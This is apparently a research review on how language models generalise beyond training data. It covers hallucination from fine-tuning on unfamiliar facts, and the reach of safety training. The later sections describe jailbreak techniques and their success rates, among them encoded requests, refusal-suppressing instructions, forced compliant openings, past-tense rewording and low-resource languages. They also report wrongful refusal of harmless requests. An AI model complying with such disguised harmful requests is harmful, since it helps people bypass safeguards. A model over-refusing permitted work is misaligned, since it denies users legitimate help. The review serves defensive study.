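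The researchers tested this on Llama 2 7B, Meta's seven-billion-parameter model, using two sets of questions. MMLU is a four-option multiple-choice test, and TriviaQA asks trivia questions with short answers. To measure how unfamiliar a question was, they gave the pretrained model a few solved examples followed by that question. For MMLU, they scored each question by the negative log of the probability the model gave the right letter. Questions scoring above 0.36, which corresponds to a probability below about 70%, counted as unfamiliar. For TriviaQA, they sampled 12 answers to each question and counted it as unfamiliar if more than six were wrong. The test questions came from the same source as the fine-tuning questions, so an unfamiliar test question had the same style as the training examples.

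The unfamiliarity score measures failure, so accuracy was bound to fall as the score rose. It also mixes missing knowledge with other difficulties, since an MMLU question can score high because it requires a hard calculation. The score doesn't determine which wrong answers the model gives, so those answers are the informative result.

### Changing the labels

In the first MMLU experiment, A, B, C and D were equally common as labels for both familiar and unfamiliar examples. In the second, the familiar examples kept this even mix, but half of the unfamiliar examples were labelled B and half were labelled C. Both models gave the right letter the highest probability on familiar test questions. As questions became more unfamiliar, the first model's probabilities approached 25% for each letter. The second model's approached 50% each for B and C, even when the right answer was A or D. If the second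 model had only become less certain, it would have spread its probability over all four letters.

Kang and colleagues fine-tuned three models on TriviaQA. They trained the first on the correct answer to every question. For the second, they replaced the answers to unfamiliar questions with "I don't know". For the third, they used the same number of "I don't know" labels but assigned them regardless of familiarity. As test questions became less familiar, the first model gave more wrong answers and the second abstained more often. The third abstained about equally often on familiar and unfamiliar questions.

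The third model's results show that the second model didn't abstain simply because it had often seen "I don't know" in training. The "I don't know" labels have to be attached to unfamiliar questions, which also means that the model has some internal signal of what it knows. The second model generalised successfully when it abstained, because it applied a pattern from its training examples to new questions. The first model did much the same. Its training data paired unfamiliar questions with specific, plausible answers, and it gave answers of that kind to new unfamiliar questions.

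This supports only part of the claim that failures rise with distance from the training data. A question's unfamiliarity to the pretrained model predicted when the model would fall back on the blind guess, but the fine-tuning labels determined whether that guess was a falsehood or an abstention. The hypothesis also covers only the extreme case of entirely unfamiliar questions. Kang and colleagues note that many real questions are partly familiar, and they have no comparable account of how models answer those.

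### The same effect in ordinary instruction data

Trivia labels are much simpler than the long answers that developers use to train assistants. Becker, Kemmler and colleagues (2026), in *Stick to What You Know*, tested the idea on conversations written by volunteers, using the newer model Qwen 3 4B. They split each training answer into separate claims and asked the pretrained model five questions about each claim. They counted a claim as known if the model's answers supported it on at least two questions and contradicted it on at most two.

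They then built three training sets with the same prompts, 1,777 answers and 302 refusals. Only the share of known claims among the factual claims in the answers was meant to differ. After training, they asked each model for biographies of 500 people and checked the claims against Wikipedia:

| Known claims in training answers | Refusals | Supported claims | Share of claims supported |
|---|---|---|---|
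| 100% | 214 | 2,679 | 51.8% |
| 50% | 13 | 4,268 | 39.5% |
| 0% | 4 | 3,680 | 39.1% |

All three models were trained on 302 refusals, but only the first refused often. This fits the blind-guess hypothesis, because in the other two training sets unfamiliar material also appeared in confident answers and so was not always paired with refusal. The harm was far from proportional to the share of unknown claims, since a training set with half its claims unknown did nearly as much harm as one with all of them unknown.

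The first model was cautious, but it also produced the fewest true claims. The training answers also differed in length, from an average of 16.5 claims in the first set to 12.6 in the third, which may account for some of the difference. Becker and colleagues trained another model with their full method, which removes unknown claims and keeps the rest. That model refused 30 of 541 prompts in a test of instruction-following. Most of those prompts asked for creative writing, which requires little factual knowledge, so refusal had spread to prompts that didn't call for it.

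### Changing the reward

Reinforcement learning gives a cleaner test of incentives, because researchers can change the reward for abstaining without changing the questions. Kang and colleagues gave the model a fifth option on MMLU questions, E, for abstaining. A right answer scored +2 and a wrong one −3. Abstaining scored −3 under one reward function and 0 under the other.

A blind guess among four options is right a quarter of the time, so its expected reward is

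0.25·2 − 0.75·3 = −1.75

The expected reward for a blind guess is between −3 and 0. Abstaining, by choosing E, earns −3 under the first reward function and 0 under the second, so a model that doesn't know the answer should guess under the first and abstain under the second. The two models moved towards these responses as questions became more unfamiliar, although both had started from the same model, which had learned to choose E half the time.

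When abstaining scores 0, these rewards work like the penalties for errors described earlier, and answering is better than abstaining only above 60% confidence. When abstaining scores −3, answering is better whenever it has any chance of being right. This advantage is tiny on TriviaQA, where a blind guess is nearly always wrong. If one guess in a hundred is right, guessing scores −2.95 on average, only 0.05 more than abstaining. The model trained with −3 for abstaining still learned to guess on unfamiliar trivia questions.

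Neither reward function supplied the answers the model lacked, and with better generalisation the model would not have needed the fallback on any question whose answer it could work out. So the model needs a fallback on certain questions because it generalises imperfectly, and the reward determines what that fallback is. The experiment directly supports the mechanism behind the argument about grading, although the penalty here affected the model's own training rather than developers' choice of models.

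Reward models have the same weakness. Developers often train them to score responses because checking every response by hand would be too expensive. When all the unfamiliar responses in a reward model's training data were correct, it gave high scores to unfamiliar responses in general, including false ones. When they were all incorrect, it gave unfamiliar responses low scores. Kang and colleagues argue that scores that are too high do more damage, since they reward a language model for inventing facts.

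They therefore trained a reward model on responses that Llama 2 7B had written itself. The reward model started from the same pretrained model, so whatever it didn't know, the writer of the responses didn't know either. Its unfamiliar examples were thus mostly false and had low scores. For comparison, they trained another reward model on responses from GPT-3.5, which contained true statements that Llama 2 7B had no way to verify. They then used each reward model to train a writer of short biographies and plot summaries:

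| Training method | True facts in biographies | True facts in plot summaries |
|---|---|---|
| Example answers only | 47% | 45% |
| Reward model trained on GPT-3.5's responses | 53% | 54% |
| Reward model trained on Llama 2 7B's own responses | 64% | 80% |

The best method mainly reduced the number of false statements, while the number of true ones stayed about the same or rose. When asked about *Sam and Friends*, an early puppet show, the model trained only on example answers described a small, yellow, furry dog who lives with a boy. The model trained with the cautious reward model wrote only that the show was a series of short films featuring puppets.

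### Networks without pretraining

Some of the same researchers had already found a simpler fallback in ordinary neural networks. In *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably*, Kang, Setlur and colleagues (2023) trained networks on several collections of images and one of product reviews, then tested them on increasingly unusual inputs, such as noisier photographs. The outputs usually drifted towards a constant, which was close to the single output that would give the lowest average training loss if the network had to ignore its input. This differs from the common expectation that networks behave erratically, and with high confidence, on inputs far from their training data.

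With squared error, this constant is the average of the training outputs. For the three points (0,0), (1,1) and (2,4), the average is 5/3, so a function that behaved this way would diverge from both earlier curves and flatten out at that value. This example shows only the arithmetic, since the finding concerns inputs with many dimensions.

Kang and colleagues propose a mechanism based on how each layer of a network multiplies its input by a table of weights and adds constants called biases. In the networks they examined, unusual inputs matched the weights poorly, so the signal from the input shrank as it passed through the later layers. The biases then accounted for most of the output, and by themselves they produced something close to the constant output that best fits the training data. Kang and colleagues also prove, for a simplified family of networks, that signals outside a narrow range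 of directions shrink in this way.

Rewards also determined the fallback in a task with ten classes of photographs. A right answer earned 1 point, a wrong one lost 4, and abstaining earned 0, so the average reward for picking any class was 0.1·1 − 0.9·4 = −3.5. A network trained to predict these rewards abstained more often as the photographs became noisier, because its predictions approached −3.5 for each class and 0 for abstaining. An ordinary classifier almost never abstained, since abstaining was never the right answer in its training data. The two did about equally well on normal photographs, so testing on those alone would not have revealed the difference.

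An ordinary network's fallback reflects all of its training data, whereas a fine-tuned language model's fallback reflects only the unfamiliar part of its fine-tuning data. If it reflected all of that data, the second MMLU model would have kept giving some probability to A and D, which were common labels for familiar questions. Kang and colleagues also report that the drift towards a constant can fail on adversarial examples. An attacker can therefore look for inputs that don't trigger a cautious fallback, which makes it weak protection against jailbreaks.

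### New facts can damage old ones

Fine-tuning on unfamiliar facts can also make a model wrong about facts it used to know. Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024), in *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, studied this in Google's PaLM 2-S, using questions such as where a place is or who founded an organisation. They asked the pretrained model each question with ten prompts and drew 17 answers per prompt. A fact counted as unknown if none of the 170 answers was right. They then fine-tuned the model on sets of equal size with different shares of unknown facts.

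The model learned unknown facts much more slowly than known ones. If training stopped when accuracy on separate test questions peaked, after 5 to 10 passes through the data, the unknown facts did almost no harm, because the model had learned few of them. Longer training did a lot of harm. A model fine-tuned only on unknown facts still answered 95.6% of the best-known test questions correctly at the early stopping point, but only 55.8% after 50 passes. Across all their training sets, a simple formula described test accuracy well:

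accuracy (%) = 36.9 + 7.3k − 8.3u

where k and u are the known and unknown facts that the model has learned, each as a share of the training set. Learning unknown facts that made up a tenth of the training set thus lowered accuracy by about 0.8 percentage points.

Changing the labels helped here as well. Gekhman and colleagues took a training set with equal numbers of known and unknown facts and replaced the answers for the unknown facts with "I don't know". At the early stopping point, the resulting model answered 58.7% of test questions and got 61.8% of those right, so it was right on 36% of all questions and wrong on 22%. The model trained on the original answers was right on 43% and wrong on 57%. With longer training, the relabelled model's accuracy on the questions it answered stayed at 61.8%.

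The blind-guess hypothesis explains the success of these labels, but it doesn't explain the damage to well-known facts. It predicts that the model uses a fallback answer only on unfamiliar questions, and questions that the model always answered correctly before fine-tuning were familiar. Gekhman and colleagues suggest that the model learns a general habit of giving answers without knowing them. As evidence, they note that learning unknown facts also lowered accuracy on kinds of questions absent from the fine-tuning data, although by less (the coefficient of u was −3.0 instead of −8.3).

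### A guessing habit or interference?

In *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*, Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026) reproduced the damage in newer models, Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3.1. In their main experiment, accuracy on known facts outside the training set peaked at 93%, then fell by about 15 points as the model learned unknown facts. When they trained only on known facts, accuracy stayed stable. They compared three explanations for the fall: a habit of guessing, a lack of capacity to store facts, and interference between facts that the model represents in similar ways.

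To separate these explanations, researchers taught Qwen 2.5 1.5B that invented places were in real countries. Some places had names made from pieces of real ones, such as "Bergadena", from Bergamo and Pasadena. Others had random identifiers, such as "Loc_fcfb46ee". The model learned all the invented facts in both cases. With a million name-like places, accuracy on real places fell by 39 points, but with a million identifiers it fell by at most 4. A shortage of storage or a general habit of guessing should have caused similar damage in both cases.

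Intermediate kinds of names gave intermediate results. Before any fine-tuning, Kaplan and colleagues measured how similar the model's internal representation of each kind of name was to its representations of real cities. With 10,000 new facts of each kind, the damage rose with this similarity:

| Kind of name | Similarity to real cities | Fall in accuracy (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Random identifier | 0.45 | 2.1 |
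| Name with two random pieces | 0.58 | 3.8 |
| Name with one random piece | 0.64 | 7.2 |
| Fully name-like | 0.71 | 10.3 |

They explain this with a simple model of memory. Suppose the model represents a place by a vector k and an answer by a vector u. One training step on a new place j with answer a then changes the score of any answer y for an old place h by

η·⟨u_y, u_a − ū⟩·⟨k_j, k_h⟩

where η is the step size, ū is the average answer vector under the model's current prediction, and the angle brackets measure how far two vectors point the same way. Learning that Bergadena is in Greece thus raises the score of "Greece" for Milan, in proportion to the overlap between the two places. If enough such changes add up, "Greece" overtakes "Italy".

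The theory orders the four kinds of names correctly but fits less well when the number of facts also changes. According to the theory, total interference depends on the number of new facts times their average squared overlap with the old fact. Using the similarities in the table, this product is about 200,000 for a million identifiers and 5,000 for 10,000 fully name-like places, yet the identifiers did less damage. The measured similarities must therefore overstate the overlap that matters for identifiers. Kaplan and colleagues present the theory as qualitative, and the experiment is good evidence for interference whether or not the formula is right.

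Interference is a form of overgeneralisation, because training on one place changes the answers for similar places where the new fact is irrelevant. Contrary to the usual claim about distance, the known facts closest to the new training examples are most at risk. Similarity may not fully explain the errors. The invented facts all linked a place to a country, so the experiment does not show how much a guessing habit contributes to errors on other kinds of questions. *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs* (2025) cites work in which newly learned answers became more probable even in irrelevant contexts.

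The damage is largely avoidable. *How do language models learn facts?* (2025) reports that mixing old facts into the new training data helps only partly. Kaplan and colleagues did better by penalising changes in the model's output probabilities relative to those of an earlier copy. This cut the fall in accuracy from about 15 points to 2, and the model still learned nearly all the new facts. On ordinary instruction data, it cut the fall from 7.4 points to 1.7. The same new facts did little harm under a different training objective, so the errors came from the way training changed the model.

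### When a learned pattern does not hold

The same tendency to apply patterns to new cases produces both correct and incorrect inferences. In *Generalization or Hallucination?*, Huang, Zhu and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned five models with seven to nine billion parameters on statements about invented people. For example, the training data might state that Alice lives in Paris and speaks French, and that Raul lives in Paris. A model that infers Raul speaks French has generalised sensibly. If the data instead state that Alice lives in Paris and codes in Java, the model may infer that Raul codes in Java, which the paper calls a hallucination.

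Each experiment paired five facts, such as cities, with five implications, such as languages. The models learned the fact for every person but the implication for only 20% of them. For the other 80%, Huang and colleagues ranked all ten answers by the probability the model gave them and recorded the rank of the answer that fitted the pattern, with 0 as first place. The average rank was between 0.00 and 0.13 for the true association between cities and languages, and between 0.15 and 4.55 for four invented associations, one of which paired cities with the wrong languages.

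Ordering the ten answers randomly would give an average position of 4.5. A model that had learned only that the answer should be a language would put the five languages first in random order, giving an average of 2. Of the 20 results for invented associations, 17 were below 2, so most models had learned something about the particular pairs. The other three results, 3.63 and 4.55 for Qwen-2-7B and 2.10 for Mistral-7B, are consistent with having learned none of the pairs. The models therefore learned invented associations less reliably than the true one, probably because pretraining had already taught them which languages people speak in which cities.

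Huang and colleagues explain why a model carries such a pattern over to new people by analysing a very small language model with one layer. A two-by-two table conveys the idea, with 1 for a statement in the training data and a question mark for the one that is missing:

| | Alice | Raul |
|---|---|---|
| Lives in Paris | 1 | 1 |
| Codes in Java | 1 | ? |

Both 0 and 1 fit the training data. If training selects the matrix with the smallest sum of squared entries, it fills the empty cell with 0, because the sum is then 3 instead of 4. The nuclear norm is the sum of a matrix's singular values, and it tends to be small when the rows are multiples of one another. If training selects the matrix with the smallest nuclear norm, it fills the cell with 1, because the norm is then 2 instead of √5 ≈ 2.24.

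The solution gradient descent finds depends on how the network stores its weights. Huang and colleagues compared a network that stores one large matrix with one that stores two matrices and multiplies them, as real language models do. Both can represent the same functions, and both fitted the training data perfectly. The single matrix reached the solution with the smallest sum of squares, which did not extend the pattern to the new people. The product reached the solution with the smallest nuclear norm, which did. In that solution, the right answer's score for a new person exceeds every other score by at least the smaller of 1 and √(m_train/m_test), where m_train and m_test are the numbers of people with and without a stated implication. With a 20/80 split, this minimum margin is √0.25 = 0.5, compared with at least 1 for the training examples.

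This is the same problem as the two curves, but here the algorithm is known to choose one solution over the other because it is simpler. That preference helps if the pattern holds outside the training data and causes errors if it doesn't. The algorithm has no way to determine whether living in Paris is related to coding in Java outside that data.

**The label "hallucination" fits these results poorly.** In the training data, everyone in Paris whose programming language is given codes in Java, so Java is the best guess for Raul, and the experiment scores it as the right answer. Raul doesn't exist, so the answer contradicts no fact. The paper calls it a hallucination because people know that cities don't determine programming languages, but the training examples included no exceptions that could have taught the model this. A high rank also doesn't mean high confidence, since the first of ten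 answers can have a low probability.

The experiment is better evidence about shortcut associations than about hallucination. It shows that a model can learn a link from a few examples and apply it to new cases, which will produce falsehoods wherever the link doesn't hold. A closer test of hallucination would use real people, so that the inferred answers could be checked, or include some Parisians who code in other languages and measure whether the model becomes less certain.

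### Where researchers can measure coverage

None of these experiments measured how much the pretraining data contained about each question. Such measurements are easier with world models, the networks described earlier that predict how a scene will change. *Hallucination in World Models is Predictable and Preventable* trained one with 350 million parameters on 200 simulated games and robot tasks, and held back ten more for testing. The researchers had all the training recordings and could produce new ones, so they could measure gaps in the data and fill them.

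On the ten unseen tasks, the original model's predicted video was much worse than repeating the last image. After fine-tuning on 50 new recordings per task, chosen to cover situations where the model seemed unreliable, its predictions were better than repetition. For the tasks the model had seen, the researchers changed only how often each one came up in training. The 20 tasks with the most data had supplied 26% of all images, and the 20 with the least only 0.7%. After further training that used every task equally often, the squared error of the predicted video fell by 0.88 decibels, or roughly 18%.

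More data helped only if it covered what the model needed to learn. Adding recordings in which the agent did nothing greatly improved the predicted images on unseen tasks, but the model's average score when planning actions fell from 0.276 to 0.163 on a scale from 0 to 1. The recordings showed the new scenes but not how actions change them. Each task was attempted only three times, so small differences between scores mean little, but this drop is large.

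The study also compared ways of predicting which tasks would go wrong. A common measure of such predictions is the chance that a failing case gets a higher risk score than a sound one, so 0.5 is no better than a coin toss:

| Predictor | Model ignores actions | Predicted scene goes wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Number of training images for the task | 0.596 | 0.534 |
| Distance to the nearest training examples | 0.814 | 0.731 |
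| Amount of movement in the scene | 0.803 | 0.927 |
| Signals of the model's own instability | 0.868–0.887 | 0.919–0.939 |

Distance from the training data predicted failure far better than the number of training images did, which supports the distance claim. But movement, a simple measure of difficulty, predicted ignored actions about as well as distance did, and predicted scenes that went wrong much better. Difficulty may therefore explain part of the apparent effect of distance. The interventions are stronger evidence than these correlations, because they changed the data and the errors fell.

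Filling gaps may not work as well for facts in text. Fifty recordings of a game can improve predictions in many situations they don't show, because the same physics applies throughout, but arbitrary facts such as birthdays follow no shared pattern.

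## Experiments on how far safety training reaches

Safety training pairs a sample of harmful requests with refusals, much as the experiments in the last section paired unfamiliar questions with "I don't know". Developers also want the model to refuse these requests in other forms, such as another language, an encoding or a fictional setting. Models often fail to do this, and Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt (2023), in *Jailbroken*, attributed the failures to the two causes introduced earlier, mismatched generalisation and competing objectives. Researchers still use their account.

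### The origin of the two-part account

Mismatched generalisation arises because pretraining covers far more kinds of text than safety training does. GPT-4 learned a common computer encoding during pretraining and can follow instructions written in it, but its safety training probably included few encoded requests.

Competing objectives arise because developers train one model to predict text, follow instructions and refuse harmful requests. A prompt can combine a harmful request with a harmless-looking instruction about how to word the answer, so an ordinary refusal would break the instruction. Every response then does badly on at least one of these objectives, and the most probable response may be the harmful one.

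Wei and colleagues tested GPT-4, GPT-3.5 Turbo and Claude v1.3, which are all now several generations old. They took 32 harmful requests from OpenAI's and Anthropic's own safety tests, tried about 30 kinds of prompt on each, and labelled the responses by hand. An attack counted as successful if the response addressed the harmful request, whether or not it was accurate:

| Kind of prompt | GPT-4 | Claude v1.3 |
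|---|---|---|
| Plain request | 3% | 0% |
| Encoded request | 34% | 38% |
| Instructions that discourage a refusal | 25% | 16% |
| Most successful combination for each model | 94% | 84% |
| At least one method worked | 100% | 100% |

GPT-4 and Claude both refused a further 317 requests when asked plainly, but 96% of these requests succeeded on GPT-4 and 99% on Claude with at least one of the three strongest jailbreak methods.

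GPT-3.5 Turbo gave harmful answers to only 3% of the encoded requests, because it mostly couldn't read them. The encoding was presumably as rare in its safety training as in GPT-4's, so being unlike the safety examples was not enough for a request to cause a jailbreak; the model also had to understand it. Wei and colleagues conclude that larger models can have more such gaps, since safety training may not cover their new abilities.

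The evidence for competing objectives comes from pairs of similar prompts. One prompt included an instruction to begin the reply with words that made refusal unlikely, and it worked on GPT-4 for 7 of the 32 requests. It worked for 2 when the instruction was to begin with a neutral greeting. Another prompt included rules that discouraged refusal. It worked for 8 requests, but for none when the rules were reversed. The prompts in each pair are about equally unusual, so their strangeness alone can't explain the difference. The second comparison is less well controlled than the first, because the reversed rules encouraged the model to refuse.

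Wei and colleagues had no access to the training data, so they could confirm their account only indirectly. The two causes are also hard to tell apart in practice. *A Domain-Based Taxonomy of Jailbreak Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models* (2025) illustrates competing objectives with a harmful request disguised as an educational question. The same prompt could illustrate mismatched generalisation if the safety examples included no educational questions of that kind.

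### Is a conflict between aims a gap in the examples?

A jailbreak that works through competing objectives need not be a failure to generalise. The model may recognise the disguised request as equivalent to the plain one and still comply, because following instructions outweighs refusing. Wei and colleagues argue that larger models and more data won't solve this problem, since the trade-off is part of what training optimises. For example, the penalty for moving away from the earlier model, described in the section on theory, works against safety even during safety training.

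One can reply that competing objectives are another kind of missing coverage, because they conflict only when the training examples don't show which should take priority. If the training data contained enough examples of refusing harmful requests that came with instructions that encouraged compliance, a well-fitted model would refuse in such cases.

*Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (Qi, Panda and colleagues, 2024) supports this reply with evidence that safety training mainly changes the first few tokens of a response. On 330 harmful requests, the chat version of Llama 2 7B began 96.1% of its responses with "I cannot" or "I apologize". The version without safety training gave harmful responses to 68.6% of the requests, but this fell to 2.1% when the researchers supplied the first words of a refusal for it to continue. A model can therefore appear safe after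 learning little more than how to begin a refusal.

In the opposite test, the researchers supplied the opening of a harmful answer. The safety-trained models continued it more often as the opening got longer, and the rate of harmful responses rose from near zero to over 50%. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) reports that signals inside the model distinguish harmful answers more clearly as the answers get longer, so the model seems to continue despite having information that could trigger a refusal.

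Qi and colleagues attribute this to missing examples. People who write training responses have no reason to start a harmful answer and then refuse. In reinforcement learning, the model produces its own responses, and once it reliably begins with a refusal, it rarely produces a harmful opening that it could learn to recover from. The researchers added training examples that begin with harmful text and turn into a refusal. This changed the model's probabilities further into the response and often made it more resistant to common attacks, including ones that work by making a compliant opening more likely.

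Their result supports the reply for one important kind of conflict, but the two causes still differ. In mismatched generalisation, the safety examples provide too little information about how to handle the new input. In competing objectives, the model has learned two patterns well from its training data, "follow harmless instructions" and "refuse harmful requests", and they lead to conflicting responses to a new prompt. More examples can teach the model which pattern to follow, but they can't remove the conflict if training still rewards compliance on very similar prompts, as it must when some of those prompts are harmless.

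### Other languages and wordings

Languages offer a natural test of coverage, because researchers can translate the same request into many of them. Aziz, Hanif and Koto (2026), in *Low-Resource Safety Failures Are Action Failures, Not Representation Failures*, tested three models with seven to nine billion parameters in 23 languages. They grouped the languages by their share of Common Crawl, a large public collection of web pages, and used 572 harmful test requests per language:

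| Share of web text | Examples | Harmful requests refused |
|---|---|---|
| Above 1% | English, German, Japanese | 87.9% |
| 0.1% to 1% | Arabic, Korean, Hindi | 78.9% |
| Below 0.1% | Swahili, Burmese, Yoruba | 43.9% |

The distance claim predicts this pattern. The models refused only 9.8% of harmless requests in the rarest languages, so the drop did not come from a shift towards refusing at random. However, web share is a rough measure because it describes pretraining rather than safety training. A model may also understand a rare language less well. The models also differed greatly. In the rarest languages, Gemma 2 still refused 70.3% of harmful requests, while Qwen 2.5 refused only 28.8%.

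Poor understanding is at most part of the explanation. Aziz and colleagues found that the models' internal signal of harmfulness still separated harmful from harmless requests in the rarest languages, though it was weaker there. *The Illusion of Cross-Lingual Safety in Low-Resource Languages* (2026) finds only weak connections between prompts in such languages and the internal patterns that safety training in English relies on. Both findings are consistent with a model that has some information about harm but has not learned to use it to refuse reliably in every language.

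Small changes of wording can matter as much as a change of language. In *Does Refusal Training in LLMs Generalize to the Past Tense?*, Andriushchenko and Flammarion (2024) had GPT-3.5 Turbo reword 100 harmful requests as questions about the past. GPT-4o complied with 1% of the original requests and 57% after a single rewording. With up to 20 attempts per request, it complied at least once for 88%. Claude 3.5 Sonnet went from 0% to 53% over 20 attempts. These models are old, so the test is best read as a historical demonstration of how narrow a learned refusal could be.

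A question in the past tense is ordinary text and close in meaning to the plain request, so it would have counted as familiar under any measure of distance based on wording or topic. Questions about the future succeeded less often, at 61% for GPT-4o and 5% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Andriushchenko and Flammarion suggest that the safety examples may have included more hypothetical or future requests, or that models treat questions about history as less harmful. The second would be a shortcut association, because most questions about history are harmless. The attack also worked less well for harassment and disinformation, where certain words alone may trigger a refusal. Both observations suggest that the models had partly learned to refuse based on wording rather than the kind of help requested.

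### Does one kind of example protect against others?

**More refusal examples of the same kind do not reliably extend protection to other kinds of attack.** In *Safety Reasoning with Guidelines*, Wang, Qin and colleagues (2025) trained the Llama 3.1 8B base model to refuse plain harmful requests, using either 800 harmful and 2,500 helpful requests or 5,000 harmful and 30,000 helpful ones. The larger set reduced the success rate of plain harmful requests from 7.5% to 3.5%, and of past-tense requests from 66% to 50%. But the success rate rose from 31.5% to 45.5% for role-play prompts and from 84% to 92% for attempts at persuasion. The larger set also had a smaller share of harmful requests (about 14%, compared with 24%), so it may have taught compliance more strongly. The experiment can't separate this from the effect of having more refusals.

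They argue that the refusal-trained models have enough safety knowledge but fail to use it. When they drew up to 128 responses per prompt and counted an attack as failed if any response was safe, attack success rates fell by 60% on average. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because a model that responds safely only 5% of the time has a 99.9% chance of giving at least one safe response in 128 independent draws. The test shows that the models can still produce safe responses, which is a much lower standard than knowing when to refuse.

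Training against one attack can also leave a model open to another. Andriushchenko and Flammarion tested R2D2, a model trained against an automated attack that adds strings of characters to a request. Rewording the requests raised the attack success rate from 23% to 98%. Shida, Imai and Kansa (2026) found in *Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment* that one model complied more often when attack techniques were combined than when they were used singly. This suggests that protection learned against separate techniques may not extend to their combinations.

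Training a model on refusals can make it easier to jailbreak. In *Response-Based Knowledge Distillation for Multilingual Jailbreak Prevention Unwittingly Compromises Safety*, researchers fine-tuned smaller models on a larger model's refusals in several languages. Jailbreaks then succeeded more often on every smaller model, by up to 16.6 percentage points. Removing the nuanced refusals of borderline requests from the training data reduced or reversed this increase. The smaller models had presumably learned something other than the intended rule from those refusals.

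Protection can transfer much better when training changes a different part of the model. *AttentionSwitch* (2026) describes a defence that learns to select and rescale some of a model's attention heads, the components that move information between tokens. Trained only on plain harmful requests, it rejected 96.4% of attacks on average. Adding human-written jailbreaks and automated attacks to the training data raised that to only 96.6% and lowered wrongful refusals from 10.3% to 10.1%. The plain examples were enough for this defence, so they can't be the only reason ordinary refusal training transfers poorly. Transfer also depends on which of the functions that fit those examples the training method selects.

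Wider coverage still helps in some cases. *Who Bridges Safety?* (2026) compares its multilingual safety training with a version that uses only widely documented languages. Both models studied did worse on two multilingual tests after the narrower training. On one of them, Qwen3-8B still gave harmful responses to 23.4% of prompts.

### Wrongful refusal

A model that learns to refuse more prompts may also refuse harmless ones, such as a question about how to kill a stuck computer process, which shares a word with violent requests. Safety training in effect fits a boundary between requests to answer and requests to refuse, and jailbreaks and wrongful refusals are errors on opposite sides of it. If training only shifts the boundary towards refusal, it reduces jailbreaks but causes more wrongful refusals. To reduce both, training has to make the model better at telling the two kinds of request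 apart.

Andriushchenko and Flammarion measured this trade-off. They fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo on past-tense versions of 50 harmful requests, each paired with a refusal, and mixed in ordinary conversations. They then tested it on 50 other harmful requests and on 100 harmless requests with similar topics:

| Refusals in the training mix | Reworded harmful requests answered | Harmless requests refused |
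|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 74% | 3% |
| 2% | 24% | 6% |
| 5% | 0% | 22% |
| 10% | 2% | 32% |
| 30% | 0% | 61% |

The model generalised well from the 50 training requests to the 50 others, so a few hundred examples were enough to close this particular gap. But raising the share of refusals above 5% had almost no further benefit and greatly increased wrongful refusals. The mix with 2% refusals gave a better compromise than Llama 3 8B, which answered 27% of the reworded harmful requests and refused 19% of the harmless ones.

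Claude v1.3 had already shown the same problem in 2023. It refused every harmful role-play prompt that Wei and colleagues tried, but it also refused a harmless question presented in the same way. It had apparently learned to treat role play itself as harmful, which protected it from those prompts but not from other kinds of attack. A low attack success rate is therefore hard to interpret without a test on harmless requests that resemble the attacks.

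### Consistency training

Most jailbreaks leave the underlying request unchanged, so a model's refusal of the plain version can be used to train it to refuse the disguised one. This is the idea behind consistency training, which Irpan, Turner and colleagues (2025) applied to jailbreaks in *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks*. They paired each plain harmful request with a disguised version and kept the pairs in which the model refused the plain request but answered the disguised one. They then trained the model to respond to each disguised request as it had to the plain one.

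Another version trains the model's internal state instead of its output. While the model reads a disguised request, the training pushes its activations, the numbers it computes along the way, towards those for the plain request, but only on the text at the end that both requests share.

Training on outputs cut the success rate of jailbreaks on Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash from 67.8% to 2.9% on one test set. Averaged over two sets, attacks succeeded 5.7% of the time after training on outputs and 38.1% after training on activations. However, the model trained on outputs wrongly refused more harmless requests that looked harmful. It answered 75.5% of them, while the model trained on activations answered 88.3%. Irpan and colleagues expect that adding harmless examples to the training would reduce these refusals, but they left such examples out to compare the methods in isolation.

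The tests mixed disguises used in training with new ones, so the averages don't measure transfer to new disguises alone. The method also relies on the model behaving well on plain requests. If a model answers a plain harmful request, it could learn to answer the disguised versions just as consistently. *Consistency Training while Mitigating Obfuscation via Rate Matching* (2026) cites work in which consistency training made existing misalignment worse.

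### Training on the model's own responses

In this form of consistency training, the target responses stay fixed while the model changes. Han, Fujimoto and colleagues (2026), in *On-Policy Consistency Training Improves LLM Safety with Minimal Capability Degradation*, argue that models then tend to memorise the surface of the examples. Their alternative starts with two copies of the same model. The student copy receives the disguised request and writes a response. The teacher copy, whose parameters stay fixed, receives the plain request and assigns a probability to each token that the student wrote. For token yₜ, the difference is

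δₜ = log p_student(yₜ | disguised request, earlier tokens) − log p_teacher(yₜ | plain request, earlier tokens)

Training adjusts the student to make the average of δₜ small. Suppose the student gives a compliant first word a probability of 0.6, while the teacher gives it 0.01. Then δₜ = log 60 ≈ 4.1, and training makes that word less probable. The student writes new responses at every step, so training corrects the mistakes the student currently makes. "On-policy" means that training uses the student's own current responses.

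For training, Han and colleagues took 100 harmful requests from HarmBench, a standard collection, and paired them with disguised versions from public datasets. They tested the models on 100 other HarmBench requests with disguises of the same type. They also trained a separate attacker model against each defended model, rewarding it for disguises that worked. This comes closer to measuring the worst-case error discussed earlier than a fixed list of attacks does:

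| Model | No defence, fixed attacks | Fixed targets, fixed attacks | On-policy, fixed attacks | Fixed targets, trained attacker | On-policy, trained attacker |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 32% | 0% | 0% | 12% | 0% |
| Qwen3-8B | 38% | 4% | 0% | 4% | 1% |

With no defence in place, the trained attacker succeeded on 97% of requests on average across the models. On the third model, OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, the two kinds of consistency training gave about equal protection. The older method's average defence rate against the trained attacker is 87% in the abstract but about 95% in the results section, which matches the figures for the individual models.

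The on-policy method clearly generalised to new requests and to disguises that an attacker had adapted to it. The evidence is weaker for entirely new forms of attack, because the training and test disguises came from the same family. With only 100 test requests, the true attack success rate could be about 3% even if no attack succeeded in the test.

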